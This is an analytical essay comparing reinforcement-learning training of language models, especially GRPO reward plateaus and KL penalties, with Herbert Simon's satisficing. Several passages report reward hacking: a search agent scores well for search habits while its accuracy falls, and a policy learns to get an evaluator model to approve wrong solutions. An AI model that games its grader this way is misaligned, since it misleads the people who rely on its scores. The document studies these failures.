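# Do trained policies behave like Simon's satisficers once their reward stops rising?

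## Simon's satisficer and the question about flat reward curves

Satisficing means looking through options until one meets a standard, then taking it and ending the search. The economist Herbert Simon described it in 1955 as an alternative to the maximiser of economic theory, who compares every option and takes the best. Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting it so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. By its textbook definition, this is a form of maximising. But in many training runs the average reward climbs for a while and then goes flat, and a model on such a plateau can look like a buyer who has found a good enough house and stopped looking. Whether such a model has actually stopped searching matters because long training sometimes ends in reward hacking, where a model scores well by a route that does not achieve the task. A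 system that really did stop at "good enough" should be less likely to come across such routes.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single maths problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. An attempt earned 1 if its final answer matched the answer key's 12.8, and 0 otherwise. The untrained model could already do most of the problem and was inconsistent only at the last step, a cube root. Of its 128 attempts, 57.8% ended in 12.7 or 12.70, which is closer to the true value, and 6.3% ended in 12.8. Within 100 steps of training, nearly every attempt matched the key. The average reward was then close to its maximum of 1, so the curve flattened.

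The researchers let the run continue. Each step drew 1,024 attempts at the same problem, so between step 100 and step 1,540 the model made nearly one and a half million attempts at something it could already do. Over that stretch, its average score on six maths benchmarks rose by another 3.4 percentage points. After about step 1,400, its attempts at the training problem began to deteriorate. By step 1,860 it was burying the correct calculation in long stretches of multilingual gibberish, but it still solved 74% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark in readable prose. A reward curve already at its ceiling shows neither change. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) repeated the exercise with logic puzzles and found that improvement carried over only to puzzles of the same type.

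Most plateaus are less clear-cut. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed and repaired training runs, Verma (2026) describes a four-billion-parameter model that learned to answer questions with a search tool and earned reward only for a correct final answer. Its reward climbed, then levelled off around step 2,000, below the score of a smaller agent that other researchers had already published. Anyone who calls both models satisfied has to explain why the larger one levelled off at a lower score.

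### Simon's rule

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon objected to how much the standard theory requires a person to know and compute. The person needs a payoff for every possible outcome, a complete ranking of those payoffs and, in the usual version, the probability of each outcome under each option. Simon saw no evidence that people do this in situations of any complexity. He proposed a series of simplifications instead, and illustrated them with a man selling a house.

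The seller first reduces the payoff to two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. He regards $15,000 as an acceptable price; anything above it is satisfactory and anything below it is not. Psychologists call this boundary the aspiration level. Simon anticipated the objection that any sensible person would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both were very satisfactory prices. He replied, first, that offers often come one at a time and the seller must accept or refuse each before he hears the next, in which case he never has to choose between the two prices. Second, where a finer scale of value does exist, two values may approximate it well enough, provided that the benefit of extra money falls quickly. With the second reply, Simon partly concedes the objection, because a seller whose two-valued payoff is only an approximation still slightly prefers the higher price.

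The seller then considers the options one at a time and accepts the first satisfactory one. If the offers are $14,000, then $16,000, then $25,000 (the first figure is invented, the other two are Simon's), he refuses the first, accepts the second and never hears the third. Simon thought chess players do much the same, playing a forced mate when they find one without checking whether another move also forces mate. In two middle-game positions he tried, a sequence of sixteen moves allowed roughly 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations, but searching for a clearly good move cut the number worth examining to fewer than 100.

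Nothing so far guarantees that a satisfactory option exists. Simon therefore let both the aspiration level and the set of options under consideration change. The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a seller who hears only low offers eventually lowers his price. People choose from the options they have thought of, usually a fraction of those available, and may look for others when none of these is satisfactory. When satisfactory options are easy to find, the set narrows. Simon expected organisms to differ in how much they relied on each adjustment, and called an organism more persistent the more it widened its set of options and the less it lowered its standard.

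An appendix to the article shows that a maximiser can also use a threshold. A seller who knows how likely each future offer is can calculate the best acceptance price for each day, which equals what he could expect to get by refusing that day and setting his prices optimally from then on. He maximises by taking the first offer that meets the day's price. Simon's ordinary seller lacks this information, so he sets a high price and adjusts it up or down in response to the offers he receives until he sells. It may be hard to tell the two sellers apart from their behaviour alone.

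### What later researchers count as satisficing

Each of those two sellers led to its own line of research. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) surveyed more than sixty years of work and found two research traditions that have little to do with each other, although both go back to the 1955 article.

One tradition studies choice under risk, where the chooser knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, or at least the distribution from which new options come. Many of its models leave out search, and a choice counts as satisficing if it uses a utility function with a built-in aspiration level, such as one that jumps from 0 to 1 at the point where a firm avoids bankruptcy. When models do include search, researchers usually work out the threshold an optimiser would set. The standard case is the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates in random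 order, cannot call anyone back and wants the best. The optimal policy is to reject the first 37% and then hire the first candidate who is better than all of them. This tradition treats satisficing as either a poor substitute for optimising or a form of it.

The other tradition deals with uncertainty, where nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance, and with intractable problems such as chess, where there are too many options for anyone to find the best. Here a satisficer has to search and use an aspiration level to decide when to stop. Researchers find satisficing rules mainly by watching people at work. Used-car dealers, for instance, start with a high price, hold it for a fixed period, then cut it by a set margin, and repeat this until the car sells. Artinger and colleagues note that an equilibrium model, in which every dealer optimises, fits the average price and the spread of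 prices in this market well. It does not predict how the price of a given car changes over time, but the dealers' rule does. The rule also explains why two nearly identical cars can have different prices when one has been on the lot longer.

A reward curve is an aggregate too, so several different underlying processes could make it level off. For the same reason, Artinger and colleagues hold that a chooser's final decisions are not enough to establish that it has an aspiration level. One has to observe what it inspects, what makes it stop and how its decision follows from what it has seen.

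Simon later also used "satisficing" loosely, to mean any choice that does not optimise. Almost every training run would qualify in this sense, since hardly anyone believes that a run finds the best possible policy, so the comparison would be true but useless. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, warn that the meaning of "satisficing" depends so much on context that it may be unclear what would refute a claim that someone satisfices. They add that once a theorist includes a penalty for computation in the payoff, the satisficer becomes a maximiser again. The comparison with trained models therefore needs the stricter sense, which requires both search and an aspiration level, and it needs criteria that a system could fail to meet.

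### Four marks of a satisficer

Simon's seller has four features of a satisficer. He is indifferent among options above his threshold, stops searching when he finds one, and widens his search when he doesn't. He also raises his threshold when success comes easily and lowers it when it doesn't.

Indifference is the easiest of these to find and to misread. In the sail problem, every attempt that ends in 12.8 earns exactly 1, whatever the quality of its working, so a perfect maximiser of that reward would be as indifferent among these attempts as a satisficer. The reward designer has already divided the outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Only a reward that scores some acceptable answers higher than others can distinguish a maximiser from a satisficer. The position of the threshold also matters. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) point out in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian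 weighting* that if the aspiration level lies between the best and second-best options, only the best one satisfies, so satisficing and optimising select the same option.

Stopping, widening and adjusting say more about mechanism, because each requires that success or failure, measured against a level, changes how the system searches. Shinriki and his co-authors study a learning rule that has this dependence by design, and it makes a useful comparison case. The setting is a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. The rule gives each machine a value,

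value = (share of past plays) × (average payout − aspiration level),

and always plays the machine with the highest value. Suppose the aspiration level is 0.6. Machine A has taken 80% of the plays and paid out on half of them; machine B has taken 20% and paid out on 40%. Their values are 0.8 × (−0.1) = −0.08 and 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.04, so the rule tries B, the machine with the poorer record, because a shortfall weighs less on an option it has hardly tried. Now lower the aspiration level to 0.45. A scores +0.04 and B scores −0.01, and the rule stays with A. It would stay with A even if B had paid out 60% of the time, since B's value would then be only +0.03.

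So the same records can lead to exploration or settled habit, depending on where the level lies. The algorithm is not completely indifferent between machines above the level, because the size of the surplus still has some effect. Shinriki and colleagues found that exploration never settles down when no machine can reach the level, and that adjusting the level based on results reduced the losses. The aspiration level is an explicit number in the algorithm's formula, and changing it changes the behaviour.

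### How reinforcement learning works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. The model is a policy because it gives each possible output a probability for each input. One complete attempt at a task is a rollout. A reward function assigns the rollout a number, for example by comparing a final answer with an answer key or by running tests on a piece of code. The training process then updates the model by changing its weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its probabilities, so that rollouts like the high-reward ones become more likely and rollouts like the low-reward ones become less likely. The next batch of rollouts comes from the updated policy, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps.

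A score of 0.7 may be good on a hard question and bad on an easy one, so each rollout's score is compared with a baseline. The rollout's advantage is how much better it scored than that baseline. Older methods train a second network to predict the score and use the prediction as the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind most of the runs discussed here, instead samples several rollouts on the same prompt and compares each with the group's average. In Verma's simple example, four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the average is 0.5 and the update favours the two right answers over the two wrong ones. If all four are right, none is better than average and the reward contributes nothing to the update. This is much of the reason the comparison with satisficing is appealing.

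Reward is seldom the only thing that affects the weights, however. Many runs add a KL penalty, which grows with the statistical distance between the policy and an earlier model, called the reference policy, to keep the two close. Some add an entropy bonus, which is extra reward for keeping the policy's choices spread out. Wang and colleagues used both by default, with small coefficients. Both terms remain when the reward curve flattens, so a plateau in reward doesn't show that the policy has stopped changing.

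The reward also rarely matches exactly what the designers wanted. The proxy reward is the score used in training, and the true reward measures what the designers wanted. Reward hacking means earning proxy reward without achieving the intended task. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking when another model does the scoring, where the policy raises its score while the quality of its responses stays the same or gets worse. Verma observed reward hacking in a later version of the search agent, which could earn points for good search habits whether or not its answer was right. The training score stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

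The two kinds of reward need not flatten together, so "late in training" is ambiguous. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) defines reward hacking as a regime in which training reward is still rising toward a plateau and the held-out objective fails to follow. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy earned reward by getting an evaluator model to answer "Yes" to questions about its solutions. The researchers kept training long after accuracy had levelled off. Reward kept rising, and accuracy then dropped sharply as the policy learned to get a "Yes" for wrong solutions. Anyone describing that run as satisficing would have to specify which curve they meant, because only accuracy had reached a plateau.

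### Two candidates for the label

The claim that a trained model satisfices can be about the training process or the finished policy. The training process samples rollouts, scores them and changes weights. The finished policy has fixed weights and usually receives no reward when people use it. Either could be a satisficer without the other being one.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives the best-known argument for distinguishing the reward used in training from what the trained policy pursues. It discusses policy-gradient training, which includes GRPO. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The update strengthens whatever computations led to the rubbish going in the bin, and these may have nothing to do with the button. The resulting robot tidies up but need not pursue reward. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected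 organisms for reproductive fitness but did not produce organisms that aim at fitness as such. One commenter accepted that learned policies are probably not pure optimisers of anything, but doubted Turner's account of how they deviate, since training does select for policies that earn a lot of reward.

Turner aimed the argument at people who expect trained policies to maximise reward, but it applies equally to anyone who expects them to satisfice on it. If a trained policy does not pursue reward, then no level of reward is its aspiration level, and the height at which reward plateaus is no evidence about the standard, if any, that the policy uses to accept an answer. That standard might concern something else, such as whether the answer looks complete.

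An agent can also look like a satisficer without having any standard for what is good enough. Before any reinforcement learning, Verma's search agent had learned by imitating examples in which people searched, found the results thin and searched again. Given a real question, it ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. A low standard could explain this, but Verma's explanation is that the model had learned what searching looks like without learning when a second search is worthwhile. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by varying the quality of the results, because a satisficer should search again when they are bad enough.

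The four marks therefore translate differently for each candidate.

| Mark | In the training process | In a policy with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference above the threshold | On a graded reward, updates no longer favour the higher of two passing scores | The policy picks among acceptable answers without regard to which is better |
| Search stops on success | Sampling or updating ends because reward has reached a level | Reasoning ends at the first answer that passes the policy's own check |
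| Search widens on failure | Low reward makes later rollouts more varied | A failed attempt leads to new approaches within the same rollout |
| Threshold adjusts | The score that counts as success rises after easy wins and falls after failures | The policy accepts weaker answers after repeated failure and demands better ones after easy success |

The sail problem is evidence that the training process does not stop as a satisficer would, because sampling continued after success at step 100 and went on for well over a thousand steps. An engineer who halts a run when its reward goes flat follows a rule much like Simon's, but in that case the engineer is the satisficer. The comparison is less clear-cut for the adjusting threshold. GRPO's group average rises as the policy improves, so a score that counted as a success early in training may count as a failure later. This resembles an aspiration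 level that rises when success comes easily. Unlike Simon's seller, though, the algorithm still distinguishes among scores above the average and reinforces the highest most strongly.

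## What the reward gradient does when reward stops rising

How far GRPO's group average resembles an aspiration level depends on what the training process does with it. Policy-gradient methods sample rollouts and change the model's weights in the direction

average of [(reward − baseline) × ∇ log π(rollout | prompt)].

Here π(rollout | prompt) is the probability that the policy gives to the rollout, and ∇ log π is the change of weights that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. The size of the gap between reward and baseline sets the strength of the push. GRPO also divides this gap by the spread of scores in the group:

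advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + δ).

The tiny constant δ prevents division by zero. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage.

### Pass or fail

A pass/fail grader sorts answers into two classes, as Simon's house seller sorts prices, so the advantages depend only on how many rollouts in the group passed. If they all passed, every advantage is zero. Researchers call this a zero-variance group, and it contributes nothing to the reward gradient.

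In mixed groups, as in the sail problem, the reward does not depend on the working. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check each step in a trained policy's solutions to 500 maths problems. In the solutions with correct answers, 6.6% of the steps were wrong, and GRPO reinforces those steps along with the rest.

The pressure from reward fades gradually as the policy improves, because groups that include a failure become rarer. If a policy solves a prompt 90% of the time, the chance that 16 rollouts all pass is 0.9<sup>16</sup>, or about 19%. The chance is 44% at a success rate of 95%, and 85% at 99%. But when a group does include a lone failure, the update against it is stronger. If 15 rollouts pass and one fails, the mean is 0.9375 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.9375)/0.242, or about +0.26, and the failure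 has (0 − 0.9375)/0.242, or about −3.87. In an evenly split group, each failure would have an advantage of −1.

*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) combines the two effects. The average size of the gradient scales with √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. This factor is 0.50 when the policy succeeds half the time, 0.30 at 90% and 0.10 at 99%, so even at 99% the gradient is about a fifth of its maximum size. Simon's seller stops searching at the first acceptable offer, but the reward gradient doesn't stop until the policy succeeds every time. In the sail-problem run, a 1% failure rate would have left about ten failures among the 1,024 attempts at each step.

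### Failed groups and graded scores

The policy resembles Simon's seller only when its rollouts succeed. Simon's seller would respond to failure by looking for other buyers or lowering his price. But if all 16 rollouts fail, every advantage is again zero, and GRPO's reward term contributes nothing to the update, just as when they all succeed. *COPO* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that training must eventually stall for this reason, once the policy has mastered the easy problems and never samples a correct answer to the hard ones.

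Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, studied this condition in coding models. They calculate that most groups of eight attempts fail on every attempt once the success rate drops below 8.3%. By the same arithmetic, most succeed on every attempt above 91.7%. They trained versions of a three-billion-parameter model to imitate worked solutions for 1.0 to 5.8 passes through the data, then ran 400 steps of GRPO on each. The version with the most imitation training started with the best single-attempt score and ended up the worst. Its peak chance of solving a test problem within ten attempts was 48%, compared with 81% for the version with the least imitation training.

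In one run, the single-attempt success rate of the most heavily imitation-trained version fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2.0% at step 200. At 2%, all eight rollouts fail about 85% of the time, which leaves no reward gradient. The policy's choices also became less varied during training, whereas a dissatisfied satisficer would have tried more alternatives. The missing gradient explains the policy's incomplete recovery better than its fall, since a zero gradient by itself leaves a policy unchanged. Aphale and Liu attribute some of the later erosion to momentum left in the optimiser and to weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. A larger model from another family, which started with success rates of 35% to 41%, did not collapse under the same training.

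Graded scores also break the likeness to a satisficer, because small differences in score can still produce large advantages. Suppose a grader awards fractions of a point and the policy has settled at about 0.90. If eight rollouts score 0.90 and eight score 0.91, the standard deviation is 0.005 and the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if eight had failed outright and eight had succeeded. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages would be a hundred times smaller than in the pass-fail case. The constant δ shrinks the advantages noticeably only when the standard deviation is close to δ.

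| Scores in a group of 16 | Advantage of the higher scores | Advantage of the lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| All 1, or all 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fifteen 1s, one 0 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| One 1, fifteen 0s | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| Eight 1s, eight 0s | +1 | −1 |
| Eight at 0.91, eight at 0.90 | +1 | −1 |
| One at 0.91, fifteen at 0.90 | +3.87 | −0.26 |

A satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.85 would be indifferent between 0.90 and 0.91. But if one rollout scores 0.91 and the rest of its group score 0.90, GRPO gives that rollout the largest advantage possible in a group of that size, even though the reward curve looks flat on an ordinary chart. If the difference is only random variation in the grader, the update reinforces noise. Whether a trained policy keeps pursuing small gains late in training therefore depends partly on whether the grader gives whole points or fractions.

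### Plateaus at the ceiling and below it

Two runs whose reward curves look identical can have very different gradients. Suppose both have levelled off at an average of 0.6 with a pass/fail reward. In the first, the policy always solves 60% of the prompts and never solves the other 40%. Every sample in a group then gets the same reward, so reward produces no gradient on any prompt. In the second, the policy solves each prompt 60% of the time. Only about one in 3,500 groups of 16 samples then has uniform rewards, so nearly every prompt produces a reward gradient.

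When reward plateaus at its maximum, nearly every rollout already earns full reward, so a pass/fail reward has little left to correct. A plateau below the maximum has several possible causes, only some of which even superficially resemble satisfaction.

In the first run above, exploration failed. Better answers exist, but the policy never samples them on the hard prompts, so training has nothing to reinforce. Han and colleagues describe this plateau, which in Simon's terms is a failed search.

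A policy can also settle on one mediocre approach. Language models use the softmax function to turn raw scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities, and the function is saturated when one option's probability is close to 1. Suppose one approach to a task earns a reward of 0.7, another earns 0.9, and the policy takes the better one with probability q. The plain policy gradient on the difference between their raw scores is then q(1 − q) × 0.2. This is 0.05 when the policy is equally likely to take either approach, but 0.0002, or 250 times smaller, when it takes the better one once in a thousand tries. At that rate, a group of 16 attempts would include the better approach less than 2% of the time.

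The size of the reward doesn't explain why this policy stays with an approach that earns 0.7, even though it looks like someone content with that amount. If the two approaches earned 0.1 and 0.3, the gradient would be just as small and the policy just as stuck. An experimenter could tell a satisficer from a saturated policy by lowering the reward for the habitual approach. A satisficer would start searching once the reward fell below its aspiration level, while a saturated policy would keep using the same approach.

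In other runs the policy is still changing a great deal. All prompts share one set of weights, so an update that improves performance on geometry may worsen it on algebra. If success rises from 0.5 to 0.7 on half of the prompts and falls from 0.7 to 0.5 on the other half, the average stays at 0.6 even though the policy has not stopped changing. Verma's search agent levelled off below the score of a smaller model, and its reward curve is compatible with any of these causes. Success rates for individual prompts would narrow them down.

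### How often the gradient vanishes

Yu and colleagues counted zero-variance groups, in which all eight rollouts earn the same reward, in a standard GRPO run on MATH, a set of competition-style problems. Of 16,882 training steps, 9,922 (58.8%) produced zero-variance groups. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late. For those groups, only the KL penalty contributed to the update.

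The figure shows that the reward gradient is often absent well before a run ends, but it is limited evidence about satisfaction because it combines groups in which every rollout succeeded with groups in which every rollout failed. A comparison with satisficing has to treat the two differently. The share of steps with some reward gradient also fell only modestly, from 46.4% to 38.2%, so late in the run it was still more than four-fifths of its early level.

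Kim and colleagues separate success from failure for a different model, a 1.5-billion-parameter one that had already learned to reason from a stronger model. It attempted each of the 7,500 MATH training problems 128 times. It solved 2,455 problems every time, another 2,147 between 121 and 127 times, and the remaining 2,898 at most 120 times, with some never solved. In a model like this, when the reward gives no gradient, it is usually because all the attempts succeeded.

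### Restoring pressure on saturated prompts

Engineers call a prompt saturated when the policy answers it correctly almost every time, and they often discard it. Han and colleagues describe how DAPO, a variant of GRPO, replaces prompts whose rollouts all pass or all fail with newly sampled ones. Dropping the solved prompts is a little like Simon's rule, because effort moves elsewhere once a result is good enough. Dropping the failed ones goes against the rule, because Simon's seller keeps looking when offers fall short.

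Several methods from 2026 keep the saturated prompts and make them informative again. Kim and colleagues take a rare wrong attempt at a problem the model nearly always solves, cut it off partway and have the model continue from there. They try cuts at between 10% and 90% of the attempt's length to find a point from which the model recovers about half the time, because a pass/fail reward gives the strongest gradient there. Training on these truncated attempts raised the average score on five maths benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%, compared with 40.7% for ordinary training on the same saturated problems and 44.0% for training on an equal number of new, medium-difficulty problems. When gains levelled off again, the researchers collected fresh mistakes from the updated model and got further improvement. However, the trained models became slightly worse at continuing from a correct opening.

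The model could therefore learn more from those problems than it had by the first plateau. This result is still consistent with the satisficing view, since a satisficer would also resume its search if placed in a position where its usual choice failed half the time. But the experiment does show that ordinary sampling rarely reached such positions, and that learning could resume without any change to the reward rule.

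In *Too Correct to Learn*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) change the sampling instead. Their method, Mixed-CUTS, samples half of each group in the usual way. For the other half, it starts normally, then chooses uniformly at random among the few most probable next tokens, which leads to more varied solutions and some additional failures. If all of the usual half and three-quarters of the exploratory half pass, the overall success rate is 87.5% and the group again has a reward gradient. Liang and colleagues suggest that the contrast between the two halves helps even when every solution is correct. Under a pass/fail reward, the advantage formula cannot produce that benefit, because it uses only the scores, which are identical when every solution is correct.

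They trained two models on the whole MATH training set. The larger one, Qwen3-4B, scored 26.6% on the 2025 AIME, a difficult high-school competition, after GRPO and 41.7% after Mixed-CUTS. In *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the same base model scored 27.4% after GRPO and 10.7% after Mixed-CUTS. Yang and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had solved in all eight trial attempts, whereas the full training set also contains problems it still fails. This difference may explain part of the conflict.

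Yang and colleagues also compared other remedies under the same conditions. The most effective was to ask the policy for wrong solutions and put two of them into each group of eight. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks of maths, general reasoning and instruction following.

| Training on saturated problems only | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.15 | 35.76 |
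| GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Mixed-CUTS | 30.91 | 36.79 |
| Two deliberately wrong rollouts per group | 31.53 | 41.22 |
| Extra reward from a reward model | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| Extra reward for sound reasoning | 30.01 | 38.23 |
| Extra reward for unusual approaches | 27.97 | 35.11 |
| Three imaginary zeros added to each group | 30.70 | 35.87 |

Training with plain GRPO improved the larger model by three points, even though the problems were chosen because they should have provided no training signal. The filter kept problems that the model solved in all eight attempts, but a problem it solves 95% of the time passes that filter about two times in three. Some failures must therefore have remained for training to work on.

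The extra rewards can give two correct answers different scores, whereas a pass/fail grader scores them the same. Their results were mixed, and the reward for unusual approaches left both models slightly worse than before training. For the imaginary zeros, Yang and colleagues calculated the advantages as though each group of eight successes also contained three rollouts with a score of 0, which gives every real success an advantage of about +0.6. Reinforcing every success equally in this way improved the smaller model but left the larger one almost three points below plain GRPO.

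### The baseline as an aspiration level

Economists and psychologists have long studied learners who adjust their standards to their experience. One widely used model goes back to work by Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller in the 1950s. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008) describe a modern version in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*. The learner chooses each action with some probability, which rises if the payoff is above the learner's aspiration level and falls if it is below. Izquierdo and colleagues hold the aspiration level fixed, while *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) sets it to a weighted average of the latest payoff and past aspiration levels.

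This is close to a policy gradient with a baseline. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994), in *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games*, call players who learn in this way "satisficing", and require their aspirations to match their long-run average payoffs. Weaver (2013), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, finds that the long-run average reward is also the constant baseline that most reduces noise in the limiting case where the gradient estimate is unbiased but very noisy. GRPO's group mean estimates the current average reward on one prompt and doesn't use rewards from earlier groups. If a policy suddenly gets worse, its baseline drops with the next group of rollouts, while a learner with a slowly moving aspiration level would get rewards below that level for a while.

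*Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations* (Börgers and Sarin, 2000) analyses a learner whose aspiration level moves towards the rewards it receives. This can help when the aspiration level starts too high. A learner that aspires to 0.9 when the best option always yields 0.8 will keep turning away from that option until its aspiration level comes down. But the movement also produces what psychologists call probability matching, in which the learner chooses options roughly in proportion to how often they yield a reward instead of settling on the best one.

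In a simple example, a Bush–Mosteller learner with a fixed aspiration level of 0.5 chooses between two slot machines. One pays 1 on 70% of plays and the other pays 1 on 30%, and otherwise they pay nothing. A win moves the probability of choosing the same machine again a certain fraction of the way towards 1, and a loss moves it the same fraction of the way towards 0. If p is the probability of choosing the better machine, the average change in p is proportional to 0.7 − p. The learner therefore hovers around p = 0.7 and earns 0.58 per play on average, although it could earn 0.70 by always choosing the better machine. Each loss on the better machine falls below the aspiration level and so makes the learner more likely to choose the worse one. Letting the aspiration level follow the average payoff moves the balance point only slightly, to about 0.68.

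A policy gradient on the same machines, by contrast, keeps moving the policy towards always choosing the better machine, because the average push towards it, p(1 − p) × (0.7 − 0.3), stays positive until p reaches 1. This push does not depend on the baseline. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the general result that a baseline that does not depend on the action taken leaves the expected gradient unchanged and affects only its variance. Raising the baseline pushes down every output in proportion to how often the policy samples it, and because the probabilities must still add up to 1, these pushes cancel on average. GRPO's mean includes the rollout's own score. Before the division by the standard deviation, this shrinks the average push by one-sixteenth in a group of 16 but does not change its direction.

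The analogy between baselines and aspiration levels stops here, because moving an aspiration level changes what Börgers and Sarin's learner ends up doing, whereas moving a baseline mainly changes how noisily a policy gets to the same place. This also explains the trouble with the imaginary zeros. If a policy always succeeds, lowering the baseline makes every success count as better than expected, but the resulting updates average to zero. A baseline is more like a population average in biology, which works as a point of comparison without anyone having to be satisfied with it. In *Expedient and Monotone Learning Rules*, Börgers, Morales and Sarin (2004) found that learning rules that improve from each period to the next are all related to replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which a type spreads when it does better than the average.

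The difference between a Bush–Mosteller learner and the plain policy gradient matters most after failure. If the Bush–Mosteller learner always chooses one action and its payoff falls below the aspiration level, some probability moves to the other action, even if the learner has never tried it. This is a simple form of the wider search that Simon described. Oyarzun and Sarin (2011) prove in *Learning and Risk Aversion* that a large class of rules, which they call impartial, cannot raise an action's probability from zero. A rule is impartial if it causes no average change in behaviour when all actions have the same distribution of payoffs. The plain policy gradient is impartial. A language model rarely gives any output a probability of exactly zero, but in practice it won't find a correct solution that it would sample only once in a billion attempts.

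Han and colleagues' remedy does not, on average, supply the missing dissatisfaction. When rollouts on a prompt mostly agree, their method relies more on comparing the prompt's average score with the average over the whole batch of prompts. If every rollout on a prompt fails, they all get negative advantages. But Han and colleagues note that the batch average acts as a baseline and does not change the expected direction of the update. If the policy never succeeds on a prompt, the pushes away from its failed attempts therefore still cancel on average, although any single update may move the policy towards something new.

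A grader with random errors would allow a direct test of the aspiration model. If it passed one style of answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, Börgers and Sarin's learner would keep producing both, while a policy gradient would gradually drop the second. But a policy that dropped the second style could still have another kind of aspiration level. *Learning to make risk neutral choices in a symmetric world* (DellaVigna and LiCalzi, 2001) describes an agent that always picks the lottery most likely to meet its current target and moves the target towards what it has earned. When every lottery's payoffs are symmetric around their average, this agent ends up choosing the lottery with the highest expected value.

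## How the KL penalty decides where training settles

In a run with a KL penalty, the pull towards the reference policy can grow until it cancels the push from reward. Reward then levels off, possibly well below the maximum possible, at a height that depends on how strong the pull and the push are.

### The objective and its optimum

With a KL penalty, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

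The KL divergence is the average of ln(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) over outputs sampled from the policy, where π and π<sub>ref</sub> are the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to an output. It is measured in nats. If a policy keeps only a tenth of what the reference would produce, in the same proportions, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat.

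*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few lines. For one prompt, the objective is the sum over outputs y of π(y)r(y) − β π(y) ln(π(y)/π<sub>ref</sub>(y)), where r(y) is the reward. A multiplier λ keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, a small change in any π(y) makes no difference, so

r(y) − β[ln(π(y)/π<sub>ref</sub>(y)) + 1] + λ = 0.

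Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π<sub>ref</sub>(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference policy as a prior belief and the exponential of the reward as evidence. On their view, the trained model is an updated probability distribution, and it is misleading to think of it as choosing the best action at all. It does maximise something, though, namely reward minus the penalty. This is the case Giarlotta and Petralia warned about, in which adding a cost to the payoff turns an apparent satisficer back into a maximiser.

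Suppose the reference policy solves a problem 10% of the time, and right answers earn 1 while wrong answers earn 0. At the optimum, the odds of success are e<sup>1/β</sup> times the original odds. The success rate settles at 45% if β is 0.5, at 86% if β is 0.25 and at 99.96% if β is 0.1. At 45%, right answers are 4.5 times as common as under the reference, so the penalty subtracts 0.5 × ln 4.5, or about 0.75, from each one's reward of 1. Wrong answers are rarer than under the reference, so the same formula adds about 0.25 to each one's reward of 0. Both kinds of answer end up with 0.25, so moving probability from one to the other would not raise the average reward after the penalty.

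Halving β raises the plateau from 0.45 to 0.86, with the problem, reward and reference policy unchanged. An aspiration level for reward would not explain this change, though the original reward curve alone might suggest that the policy aspires to 0.45.

GRPO also divides advantages by the spread of scores, which changes the calculation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyses an idealised version in which every round of training reaches its optimum. For pass/fail rewards, the success rate converges under mild assumptions to a level that depends on β and the reference policy's success rate, and is always higher than the reference policy's. With a reference success rate of 10% and β at 1, Mroueh's formula gives 76% after one round, 53% after the next and about 45% from then on. The first round overshoots because scores vary little when success is rare, and dividing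 by a small spread inflates the advantages, so the later fall in reward doesn't mean that training has gone wrong.

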